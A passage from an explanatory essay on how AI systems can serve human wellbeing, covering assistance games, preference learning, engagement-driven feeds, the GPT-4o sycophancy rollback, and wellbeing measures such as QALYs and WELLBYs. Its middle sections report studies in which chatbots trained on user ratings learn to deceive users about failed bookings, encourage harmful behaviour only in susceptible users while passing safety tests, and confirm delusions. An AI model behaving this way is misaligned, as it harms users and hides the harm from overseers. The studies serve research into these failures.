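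Laidlaw and colleagues also tried rewarding an assistant only for its own blocks. They warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the player from building. They did not compare AssistanceZero with full RLHF, and using assistance games to train language models is still a proposal. Minecraft is also an unusually favourable test. Hardly anyone has a complete picture of a good life, but the players had a complete picture of what they wanted to build, and it did not change while they were building.

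In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) gave the first efficient methods with guarantees for repeated games between a person and an assistant in which the person's preferences may change from round to round. Over many rounds, the average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the average reward from the best pair of fixed strategies. They proved that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless a widely believed conjecture about computation is false. The guarantee requires the person to follow a prescribed algorithm too, which few people will do. It also assumes that the sequence of preferences is fixed before the game begins, so the assistant's actions cannot change it.

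Critics question whether there is a reward for the system to discover. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that being unsure which utility function a person has is different from being unsure whether they have one. A would-be migrant who cannot rank political freedom against material security may not have one, in which case an assistant could never find it by asking more questions. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) starts from an assistance game in which the person has a single utility function and makes random errors, and argues for allowing incomplete preferences as well. This change seems sensible, since an assistant could then consider the possibility that the migrant cannot compare freedom and security.

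### Separating values from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a system cannot work out what a person values from behavior alone, even if it knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. It must also assume something about how the person makes decisions.

We can describe a person as a reward function and a planner that turns the reward function into behaviour. Any reward function fits any behaviour if we pair it with a suitable planner. For example, a man who watches videos until one in the morning may want to watch them and be good at getting what he wants. He may also hate them and reliably do the opposite of what he wants, or he may want nothing and just behave this way.

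The noisy-choice formula has the same problem. If A is worth one point more than B and β is 1, the person chooses A 73% of the time. If A is worth one point less than B and β is −1, meaning the person tends to pick the worse option, they also choose A 73% of the time, so no number of observed choices can distinguish the two cases.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do, does not help here. Adding "and he values whatever he does" to the shortest program that reproduces the man's behaviour takes very little extra code. A realistic account, in which he values sleep but gives in to temptation, is longer because it has to describe his weaknesses. Reversing both his values and his planner adds almost no code. This part of the argument is only partly formal, since the length of a program depends on the programming language.

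The result rules out learning values from behaviour alone, but it does not show that the necessary assumptions are hard to find. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, so they must share some assumptions. Assuming that people do not consistently try to defeat themselves is enough to rule out the explanation that the man hates videos. We still could not tell whether he is weak-willed or simply enjoys his evenings, and his wellbeing depends on which is true. Asking him would help, but a system also needs assumptions to interpret his answer.

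### When the system changes what people want

All of these methods become less reliable if the system can influence the preferences it is learning. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, whose recommender system can show him conspiracy theories. He scores the first one −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later one +100. Three recommendations therefore total 100 points (−100 + 100 + 100), while doing nothing scores 0. A system that maximizes the sum of the scores Bob gives at the time will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

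Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways to decide which version of a person should do the scoring. Five of them give these results for Bob.

| Who scores each step | What the system does | General weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at that moment | Converts him | Changing people can pay off |
| Bob as he is at the end | Converts him, even if it plans only one step ahead | Any influence counts as good if he ends up approving |
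| Bob as he was at the start | Leaves him alone | If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, keeps him one |
| Bob as he would have become without the system | Leaves him alone | Gives up on helping people to improve their own values |
| Every possible Bob, who must all find the result at least as good as inaction | Leaves him alone | May rule out everything except doing nothing |

They suggest that standard RLHF resembles scoring by the person as they are at the end, because raters judge a response after reading it, when it may already have influenced them. Planning only one step ahead does not solve this problem, because clickbait, for example, gets its reward immediately and the loss of trust comes later.

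Scoring outcomes by a person's original wishes can also have bad results. In a case that Carroll and colleagues adapted from Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would dislike the life. A system that serves his original ambition will make him a poet and keep him one, even though he scores every step at −10 once he is one.

These toy examples use invented numbers to show what an objective would reward, not what deployed systems do. Telling good influence from bad is still a real difficulty, because education and therapy are meant to change what people want. Carroll and colleagues suspect that no single rule will separate the two, but they point out that people help each other acceptably without one.

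### What people would want if they knew more

One approach is to choose one version of people's wishes and always score the AI by it. Carroll and colleagues put Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) in this group. Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, proposed that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be, and had matured further in one another's company. Under his proposal, the AI should act only where these extrapolated wishes agree.

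The first step is the correction that the woman with cancer needed about morphine. The other steps are far less clear. People who matured further together might end up with different values depending on how they matured, and someone has to decide which of these imagined histories count. Nobody has turned the idea into a procedure that a computer could run, so it has not been tested. It would also need the kind of assumptions Armstrong and Mindermann describe. Even a perfect extrapolation would not remove the problem of influence, because serving one version of a person can require turning them into another, as Derek's case shows.

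### Interviewing people about their values

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman's *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* describes a trial with 500 people, chosen to represent Americans by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three questions that someone might ask a chatbot. The questions came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, the parent of a ten-year-old who refused to do homework, and someone asking about the weapons that rioters carried at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

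The language model GPT-4 then interviewed the participants about how the chatbot should respond. If they answered with a slogan, it asked about choices they had made in their own lives and what they had paid attention to. It wrote the result on a "values card". One person's card might be about helping the girl make her own choice, and another's about helping her find someone with more experience to talk to. About 97% of participants ended up with a card.

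Next, GPT-4 wrote short stories about people who moved from one value to another, and participants judged whether the person in each story had become wiser. If a majority agreed, an arrow joined the two values for that context only, such as advising someone in distress. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows. To find the best value for each context, the team used PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages. It ranks a value highly if arrows lead to it from other highly ranked values, so a value can rank first without being many people's first choice. Values from women who had sought advice about abortion often ranked at the top, although nobody had labelled these women as experts.

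The participants liked the process, which took a median of 15 minutes. Of them, 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value did not win. But GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so some of the agreement may reflect how persuasively it wrote them. Participants could answer "no" or "not sure", which reduces this problem but does not remove it. The graph also leaves out conflicts that the process could not resolve, about 4% of cases by the team's count.

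Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have since extended the programme from AI systems to institutions in *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025). They call for "thick" models of value, which use concepts such as honesty or helpfulness that both describe and judge an act.

In the 2024 trial, the team showed how GPT-4 could look up suitable values during a conversation, but left training a model on the graph to future work. They asked participants whether the process was fair, but did not measure whether a girl or a parent who received the resulting advice would be better off.

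## What happens when systems are trained on clicks and approval?

Clicks, viewing times and thumbs-up ratings cost a company almost nothing to collect, while interviewing people about their values takes time. Companies that run feeds and chatbots collect these signals in huge numbers and train systems to get more of them. The signals record how someone reacted within seconds or minutes, but they rarely show whether the person was better off a month later.

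### Chips, salad and time on a feed

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that a platform can make its users worse off even if its operators only want to make them happy. They give the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. A host who concludes that the guest loves chips will refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that somebody takes it away.

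Kleinberg and colleagues model each user as having an impulsive self and a reflective self, and they treat the reflective self's preferences as the user's real ones. The impulsive self moves on to the next item whenever the current one appeals to it. The reflective self thinks ahead and decides whether to open the app, but it can close the app only when the impulsive self loses interest.

A session has two phases. In the first, the reflective self is still interested. Each item is worth v to it on average and costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After each item, the reflective self stays interested with probability q, so this phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average. In the second phase, the reflective self has had enough, but the impulsive self keeps going with probability p at each step. Kleinberg and colleagues call p "moreishness". The second phase lasts p/(1 − p)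 items on average, and each of them costs W and gives nothing back. Therefore

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

If the utility would be negative, the reflective self never opens the app. Suppose v is 1.5, W is 1 and q is 0.9, and the platform tries increasingly moreish content.

| Moreishness (p) | Items per session | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
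| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (user quits) | 0 |

The platform sees sessions get longer until the user suddenly leaves for good, but it cannot see the user's utility. Better content also makes sessions longer. If p stays at 0 and q rises to about 0.93, the user views 14 items and gets a utility of 7. The platform therefore cannot tell from the length of a 14-item session whether the user's utility was 7 or 1.

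Moreish content is not always bad, because it may also be more enjoyable. If v = 1.5 + 0.4p, utility rises from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls to 0 when p is about 0.9, where sessions are longest.

The model assumes that the reflective self is always right, though some people are glad they stayed up laughing at videos. It also assumes that users can predict how a session will go and can avoid any harm by staying away, so nobody expects to end up worse off for using the platform. The students who used TikTok but would have paid to abolish it were worse off than the model allows, because leaving on their own did not restore what they had lost.

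### What Twitter's ranking promoted

Kleinberg and colleagues' model shows how engagement and utility could diverge, but it includes no data from a real feed. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared what Twitter promoted with what its users said they wanted. Twitter's algorithm ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a post or lingering on it for two minutes.

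In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users and collected two sets of posts for each person: the first ten that the algorithm would have shown them, and the ten most recent from accounts they followed. Participants read all the posts in random order and reported which emotions each post expressed, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see posts like it.

The algorithm's posts expressed more anger than the recent ones, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political posts. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side (0.24 for each). Readers felt angrier after reading them (0.27) but also slightly happier (0.12), and they felt worse about their political opponents (0.17).

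Participants wanted the algorithm's posts very slightly more than the recent ones overall (0.06), but wanted its political posts less (0.18). Twitter's own experiments had shown that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. So time spent was a poor guide to which political posts people said they wanted, and a weak but not misleading guide across all posts.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on stated preferences. They took the roughly twenty posts each person had read, scored each one 1, 0 or −1 for "yes", "indifferent" or "no", and kept the top ten. This feed contained less anger, sadness, anxiety and political hostility than the algorithm's feed, and more happiness.

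The drawback was that almost all of the reduction in hostility came from showing fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. The feed also contained fewer posts from the reader's opponents. When the researchers broke ties in favor of non-hostile posts, instead of at random, they greatly reduced hostility without showing people more from their own side. That fix adds a goal users had not asked for, so somebody has to decide that it belongs in the objective.

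Nobody used the simulated feed, and the engagement algorithm had chosen about half of the posts that feed could show. The same people reported their feelings and preferences about each post at the same time. Someone who dislikes a post will probably say both that it made them angry and that they don't want more like it, which makes the improvement in mood less surprising.

A more recent audit, *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), found a similar gap after Twitter became X. It studied 715 American users in autumn 2024, using a language model to label the posts in their feeds for 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring. Users tended to follow accounts that expressed values similar to their own, with an average correlation of 0.30. But the values that the algorithm promoted from those accounts had a correlation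 of −0.15 with the users' own. This correlation was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans, and in a second study it was slightly positive for Republicans.

Replies may explain part of this. People mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values, but they often replied to posts that did not, presumably to argue. According to code the company published in 2023, the algorithm can weight a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. A user who argues with a post could therefore get more posts like it, and argue with those too. Epstein and colleagues did not test this explanation causally, and it rests on only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people.

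### The GPT-4o update

Rating buttons in chatbots can cause a similar problem. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The update made the model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

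OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, and this GPT‑4o update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thought this would help, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes in the update together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI acknowledged that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

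A small change in weights can be enough to do this. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer one point above a flattering one, and users' ratings put the flattering answer three points ahead. If ratings make up 20% of the total, the honest answer wins by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. If they make up 30%, the flattering answer wins by 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. (These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's statements do not give the real weights.)

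OpenAI's checks before the release did not catch the problem. The model did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy to confirm this, and it released the model because users liked it. User approval was a weak check because it had helped cause the problem. OpenAI called the release "the wrong call" and promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when the user data look good.

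The episode is good evidence that a sycophantic model can please the people who try it, but weaker evidence that the ratings caused the sycophancy, because the same update also changed how the model used more recent data and its memory of past conversations.

### Finding the users who can be misled

An experiment can isolate the effect of ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) further trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

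In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and gave it a thumbs-up if it supported them. The chatbot gave sensible advice at first, but after a few rounds of training it encouraged the harmful behavior. In another setting, users asked for help booking a trip, and the booking tool failed. The users could not see the failure and disliked hearing about it, so the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had gone through.

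Most real people would not reward a therapist for encouraging drug use, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users rewarding it. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from what they revealed about themselves and encouraged drug use only with them, while the other 98% got appropriate advice. This behaviour scores highest because the objective rewards giving each user whatever that user will approve of.

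Targeting also makes the harm hard to detect. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the chatbot trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same as before training. Reading a chatbot's reasoning may not help either. Another version, trained with 10% susceptible users, was made to reason in a private scratchpad before answering, and it nearly always justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing.

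The researchers wrote the susceptible users into the simulation, so the experiment doesn't measure how many there are in reality. It shows that models can learn to find such users through ordinary training if they exist. Harmful behaviour also emerged in larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, but all of these are far less capable than current systems, and no real person took part.

### Conversations that users like and may regret

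*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and two academic groups, analysed 1.5 million real conversations that people had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. The aim was to find out how often a chatbot "disempowers" its users, which means leaving them with false beliefs, value judgements that are not really their own, or actions that do not fit their values.

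A transcript rarely shows what a person truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. One Claude model removed conversations where disempowerment was hardly relevant, such as routine coding. A stronger one rated the potential for each kind of distortion in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. For beliefs, "severe" covers a chatbot that confirms a user's delusion or makes up information. For value judgements, it covers a user who systematically leaves moral questions to the chatbot, and for actions, one who hands over many decisions in different parts of life.

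Severe potential was rare, occurring in roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. Mild cases were much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 a day with severe potential for distorted beliefs.

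In the worst cases, Claude told people who believed they were under surveillance that their suspicions were "CONFIRMED". It called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" without having heard from them. It also wrote romantic messages, with emojis and timing instructions, that users seemed to send unchanged. Claude seldom made things up outright, and users' beliefs were most often at risk because it agreed with what they already thought. Users usually asked for these judgments and messages, and seldom objected to what they got.

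The researchers also checked whether the potential harm had happened, and found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. Some people who had sent messages written by Claude came back to say "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition. These figures are probably too low, because many people who regret following a chatbot's advice will not return to say so.

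Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average. The thumbs-up rate was below average when users seemed to have acted on a distorted value judgement or carried out a distorted action. But users who had adopted false beliefs and seemed to act on them still gave more approval than average. Training a system to maximise approval would not reward it for correcting those users.

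The drop in ratings after users had acted does not show that people generally mark down bad advice once they have followed it. The researchers often identified these cases by users' expressions of regret, and someone who has just written "you made me do stupid things" is unlikely to give a thumbs-up.

The higher ratings also need caution. Each rating applies to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. People who rate conversations may differ from those who never do. The study examined single conversations with one company's chatbot, so it could not follow anyone over weeks. The automated ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. In the rated sample, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, and the researchers could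 not tell whether the models, the users or the mix of people giving ratings had changed.

Disempowerment is also not the same as low wellbeing. A person in danger may be better off with firm instructions than with help in exploring their values, and Sharma and colleagues agree that safety should come first in a crisis. However, they cite some evidence of harm to relationships. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found, in an experiment on real conflicts between people, that talking to a sycophantic model made people less willing to repair the relationship.

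Companies do not have to train on raw ratings, so Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, the kind of reward model that Anthropic uses in training, which had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and checked which answers the preference model scored highest. Selecting the highest-scoring answers did not much change how common disempowering answers were, so the preference model did not reproduce users' apparent preference for such answers or counteract it.

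### Changing what the ratings measure

Williams and colleagues tried two ways to keep training on users' ratings without teaching the chatbot harmful behaviour. Mixing in examples from standard safety training, up to 75% of the data, improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harm. Having another model discard harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to talk users out of travelling instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather.

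Many platforms already show users short surveys about how much a post interests them and use the answers to rank their feeds. Milli and colleagues report that 18 experts from seven platforms agreed that this can make users more likely to keep coming back. They also cite an experiment by Piccardi and colleagues in which moving hostile posts further down people's Twitter feeds did not reduce how much those people liked and shared posts. These findings matter because companies that depend on advertising are unlikely to adopt a change that drives users away. But people answer very few surveys, so engagement still dominates the rankings.

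Another repair changes when people give their ratings. Someone who rates advice immediately has to guess how it will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that guess. Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, and the shop has none. If the chatbot says so, the shopper will leave with nothing. If it falsely claims that two of the televisions have 8K, the shopper will buy one and be happy until it arrives.

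In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had a second model simulate what happens after the purchase, and the rater saw the result before giving a rating. The simulation doesn't depend on the chatbot's claims, so the chatbot can no longer gain by raising false hopes. Language models played the shoppers and raters during training. Training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction while the shoppers' true utility fell below zero, whereas training with simulated hindsight raised both.

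They then tested two finished chatbots on 200 people, who each received a shopping requirement and could learn about the products only by asking. True utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something unsuitable. For a suitable product, true utility was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
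|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret (based on buyers returning the item) | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at the first row would have concluded that the two chatbots were equally good. The benefits of training on hindsight also carried over a little to other tasks. On a separate test of sycophancy, where lower is better, the original model scored 0.685, the one trained on immediate ratings 0.700 and the one trained on hindsight 0.667.

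Shopping suits this method unusually well because the researchers told participants what they needed and could easily check whether a television had it. Simulating what would happen if someone left their partner is much harder, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture consequences that unfold in many stages. Waiting for users to learn the real outcome would remove the need for a simulator, but it would not help the people in Anthropic's study who still believed something false and still pressed thumbs-up. A simulated outcome could expose such a belief only if the model running the simulation could identify the belief as false.

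## How can wellbeing be measured, and what does each measure miss?

A shopper's rating of a television, even one given with hindsight, is a poor guide to how the shopper's life is going. Governments and health services have spent decades trying to measure how well people's lives are going, because they have to choose between policies that help people in different ways. Their measures are obvious candidates for the proxy in an AI system's objective, but the choice of measure can change which of two policies looks better.

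Suppose a health service can afford only one of two programmes. Option X is a medicine that gives 100 seriously ill people one more year of life each. During that year, their health is 0.5 on a scale where full health is 1 and death is 0, and they rate their satisfaction with life at 5 out of 10. Option Y is weekly visits to 400 lonely people, which raise their satisfaction by one point for a year but don't change their health or survival.

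### Money and years of life

Gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of what a country produces, is the usual basis for comparing living standards. The visits in option Y add to GDP if the visitors earn wages, but add nothing if they are volunteers. GDP per person also doesn't show how income is distributed.

*The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's guide to judging public spending, tells officials to compare options by their costs and benefits to society, estimated in pounds where possible, and to disregard GDP. It also lets them give more weight to changes in poorer households' incomes. With the guide's elasticity of 1.3, an extra pound for a household on half the median income counts 2^1.3, or about 2.5, times as much as one for a household on the median. Even with these weights, money leaves a lot out. In *What is the public's social welfare function?*, Layard and Oparina (2026)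 argue that neither income nor what people would pay can reflect how much it hurts to fall ill or lose a job.

Life expectancy is the average number of years a newborn would live if the current death rate at every age never changed. It measures only survival, so a year in agony counts as much as any other. Healthy life expectancy improves on it by counting only the years that people can expect to spend in good health, and this figure fell for both sexes in the UK in 2022 to 2024, according to the Office for National Statistics' *Beyond GDP insights, UK measures of National Well-being* (2026).

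### Years weighted by health

A quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, is a year of life multiplied by a weight for health. For example, 100 years of life at a weight of 0.5 equal 50 QALYs. NICE, the body that decides which medicines the health service in England should fund, relies on this measure and now applies a threshold of £25,000 to £35,000 for each QALY a medicine adds (NICE, 2026).

The weights start with a questionnaire, the EQ-5D-5L. Patients report their mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. As NICE's *Better data for better decisions* explains, each answer has five levels, from no problems to extreme problems, and members of the public judge how bad the resulting health states are. They often do this by trading years of life for better health. If someone thinks ten years in a state would be as good as five years in full health, that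 state gets a weight of 5/10, or 0.5. States that people consider worse than death get negative weights.

Changing the weights can change which medicines look worthwhile. *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, from the British drug industry's trade body, ABPI, reports that NICE confirmed in August 2026 that it would adopt a new set of weights. The old set came from a 1995 survey. *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, from the health economics research group OHE, compares the two. Anxiety, depression and usual activities now matter relatively more, and mobility and self-care less. The worst possible state scores −0.57, almost the same as before, but mild and moderate problems get higher scores that are closer together.

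For example, if a treatment moves patients from a state weighted 0.5 to one weighted 0.8, and new weights put these states at 0.65 and 0.85, the yearly gain falls from 0.3 to 0.2, while the value of an extra year of life in the worse state rises from 0.5 to 0.65. NICE reports that the cost per QALY rose by 59% on average in an analysis of real medicines that do not affect how long people live. That increase would take a medicine from £25,000 per QALY to almost £40,000, which is above the threshold, even though it would help patients as much as before.

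OHE also notes that the new weights, which come from people thinking about their own health, tend to favour longer life. But when researchers ask how the health service should spend money on dying patients, many people would put better quality of life first.

The disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, measures lost health. It counts each year lost to early death as 1 and each year lived with a condition as a weight from 0 (full health) to 1 (as bad as death). Someone who lives for ten years with a condition weighted 0.2 and then dies five years early accounts for (10 × 0.2) + 5 = 7 DALYs. The World Health Organization uses DALYs to compare the burden of diseases across countries. Under the same health weights, X prevents 50 DALYs and Y prevents none.

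Both measures miss anything that does not show up as a health problem. If the woman with incurable cancer filled in the questionnaire, her answers would show that she was in pain, but not whether her grandchildren had visited. Visits to lonely people might well reduce their anxiety, so Y might earn some QALYs after all, but the measure would still miss the rest of what the visits did for them.

### How people feel from day to day

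Hedonists would rather measure pleasant and unpleasant feelings directly. Some researchers contact people at random moments through their phones and ask how they feel. Others ask people to go through the previous day one episode at a time and report how they felt in each. Kahneman proposed multiplying each rating by how long the feeling lasted and adding the results, so that two hours at 6 and one hour at 3 make a total of 15. A simpler measure is the share of the day in which a person's strongest feeling is unpleasant.

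According to HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021), the UK's Office for National Statistics asks people to rate how happy and how anxious they felt yesterday, from 0 to 10. It also asks how satisfied they are with their lives and how worthwhile they find the things they do.

Asking people how they feel in the moment avoids the memory errors that led people in the cold-water experiment to choose more pain. But it misses things people value that aren't reflected in how they feel. Nozick's deceived spouse might score very well, and a parent who is up all night with a sick baby will score badly.

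One group can also be more satisfied with life than another but in a worse mood. *Two Americas of Well-Being* (2025) used 2.6 billion social media posts to estimate both measures across the United States, and found that people were more satisfied with life in rural counties but happier in urban ones. Posts are much weaker evidence than surveys, because people in cities and in the country may write differently. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that option Y, which raises satisfaction, would also make the 400 people more cheerful.

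### Life satisfaction and the WELLBY

According to Layard and Oparina, almost 90% of governments in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, now ask people how satisfied they are with their lives. The question is attractive because respondents decide for themselves what matters. Frijters and Krekel (2022) compare the answer to a vote on what people have experienced.

A wellbeing-adjusted life year, or WELLBY, is one point of life satisfaction for one person for one year. Researchers estimate the effect of a programme or an event by comparing the life satisfaction of people in different circumstances while trying to hold everything else constant, not by asking people how much it changed their satisfaction. For example, losing a job or a spouse is associated with an average drop of about 0.7 points, according to the World Wellbeing Movement's *UK Wellbeing Report* (2026).

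The British Treasury recommends valuing a WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000, according to the OECD's *The WELLBY well-being valuation method in the United Kingdom*. The lower figure is meant to be consistent with the official value of a QALY. The upper one comes from research on what people would pay for more satisfaction, according to the UK government's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal background paper*. CEP, a research centre at the London School of Economics, puts the value of a WELLBY at £15,920 in 2024 prices. That would put option Y at about £6.4 million. In June 2026 a member of parliament asked whether the Treasury would update its 2021 wellbeing guidance, but the Chancellor did not announce an update, according to Hansard's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026).

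New Zealand's Treasury has adopted the British definition. Its budget tool puts money values on both QALYs and WELLBYs, as Carnegie UK's *Wellbeing Cost Benefit Analysis* (2026) describes.

The WELLBY leaves out people who cannot answer the question, such as babies and many people with dementia. There is no agreed version for children, although a researcher at CEP has proposed one. The WELLBY also depends on how satisfied people say they are, and people can be satisfied with their lives because they believe something false.

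Option Y produces 400 × 1 = 400 WELLBYs. Option X is harder to score because we have to compare living at a satisfaction of 5 with not living. Economists do this by choosing a neutral point, N, the level of satisfaction at which a year of life is no better or worse than not living. Option X then produces 100 × (5 − N) WELLBYs.

| Measure | Option X | Option Y |
|---|---|---|
| Life years | 100 | 0 |
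| QALYs | 50 | 0 |
| WELLBYs, if N is 0 | 500 | 400 |
| WELLBYs, if N is 1 | 400 | 400 |
| WELLBYs, if N is 2 | 300 | 400 |
| WELLBYs, if N is 5 | 0 | 400 |

### Where is the neutral point?

*Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes* (Dupret and Plant, 2026) collects eight survey estimates of the neutral point, ranging from 0.56 to 6.05. Option X beats option Y only if the neutral point is below 1, and only the lowest estimate is. The lowest estimate comes from 70 people in Ghana and Kenya, who said where on a ladder from 0 to 10 life becomes worse than dying. The highest comes from a survey about the minimum level at which it would be acceptable to live an extra year. If that figure were right, giving the patients in option X another year would harm them.

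Much of the disagreement probably arises because the studies ask different questions. In a British pilot survey by the Happier Lives Institute, respondents on average put the point where life stops being worth living at 1.26, and the point where satisfaction and dissatisfaction balance at 5.30. The figure of 2 that British guidance cites comes from an unpublished study of 75 people. Dupret and Plant calculate an average of 2.82 across all eight estimates, which would give X 218 WELLBYs, but it is hard to know what that average measures when the questions differ so much.

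Every candidate for the neutral point faces objections. Setting it at 5, the middle of the scale, seems natural because someone who is neither satisfied nor dissatisfied would seem to have a neutral life, but it implies that saving the lives of the many people around the world who score below 5 is bad for them. Setting it at 0 avoids this but implies that no life can be worse than death, even one of constant agony. Anything in between avoids both problems, but Dupret and Plant admit that it has no good theoretical justification.

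Where the neutral point lies may depend on what wellbeing is. If wellbeing is happiness, the neutral point should be where a person is on balance neither happy nor unhappy, which could be 5 on a happiness scale. If wellbeing is satisfaction with one's life, there is a case for letting people set their own neutral point. The two views could be compatible, since people who rate their satisfaction at 2 may expect to be about as happy as they are unhappy.

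Dupret and Plant advise researchers to show how their results depend on the neutral point. Saving someone who would live for thirty more years at a satisfaction of 7 is worth 60 WELLBYs if the neutral point is 5, and 150 if it is 2. An AI system that has to act can't just report both figures, but it could detect when a choice depends on the neutral point, as the choice between X and Y does, and leave that choice to people.

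### Do people use the scale in the same way?

WELLBYs can be added up only if one person's satisfaction score of 6 means roughly the same as another's, and if a step from 3 to 4 is as large as a step from 7 to 8. The Happier Lives Institute's *Can we trust wellbeing surveys?* calls these assumptions comparability and linearity. Layard and Oparina defend comparability by pointing out that satisfaction correlates with people's circumstances and behaviour, which would be unlikely if everyone used the numbers differently, though they accept that comparability is not perfect.

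Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, tested the second assumption. They asked 1,127 people in Britain and the United States to answer the life satisfaction question, then drag markers for the numbers along a line so that the gaps matched how each person had understood the scale. They measured unevenness from 0 (all gaps are equal) to 1 (a single gap takes up the whole line). The average was 0.174 among those who passed the checks for attention and understanding. Other methods gave values between about 0.12 and 0.24.

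Kaiser and Lepinteur call this "only mildly non-linear". But on a scale from 0 to 10, a value of 0.174 means that the standard deviation of the gaps is about half the average gap, which is not obviously small. The differences between people seemed mostly idiosyncratic, so some of them may cancel out in a large survey.

The researchers then reanalysed 73 economics papers on wellbeing. In about a quarter of the results, a plausible amount of unevenness could reverse the direction of the effect. Precise estimates and those from natural experiments were much less likely to reverse. The direction of the effects of income and unemployment held up fairly well, but their relative size did not. This is a serious problem for using satisfaction as an objective, because a system that divides a budget between job schemes and cash payments must compare how much good each does per pound, not just establish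 that both help.

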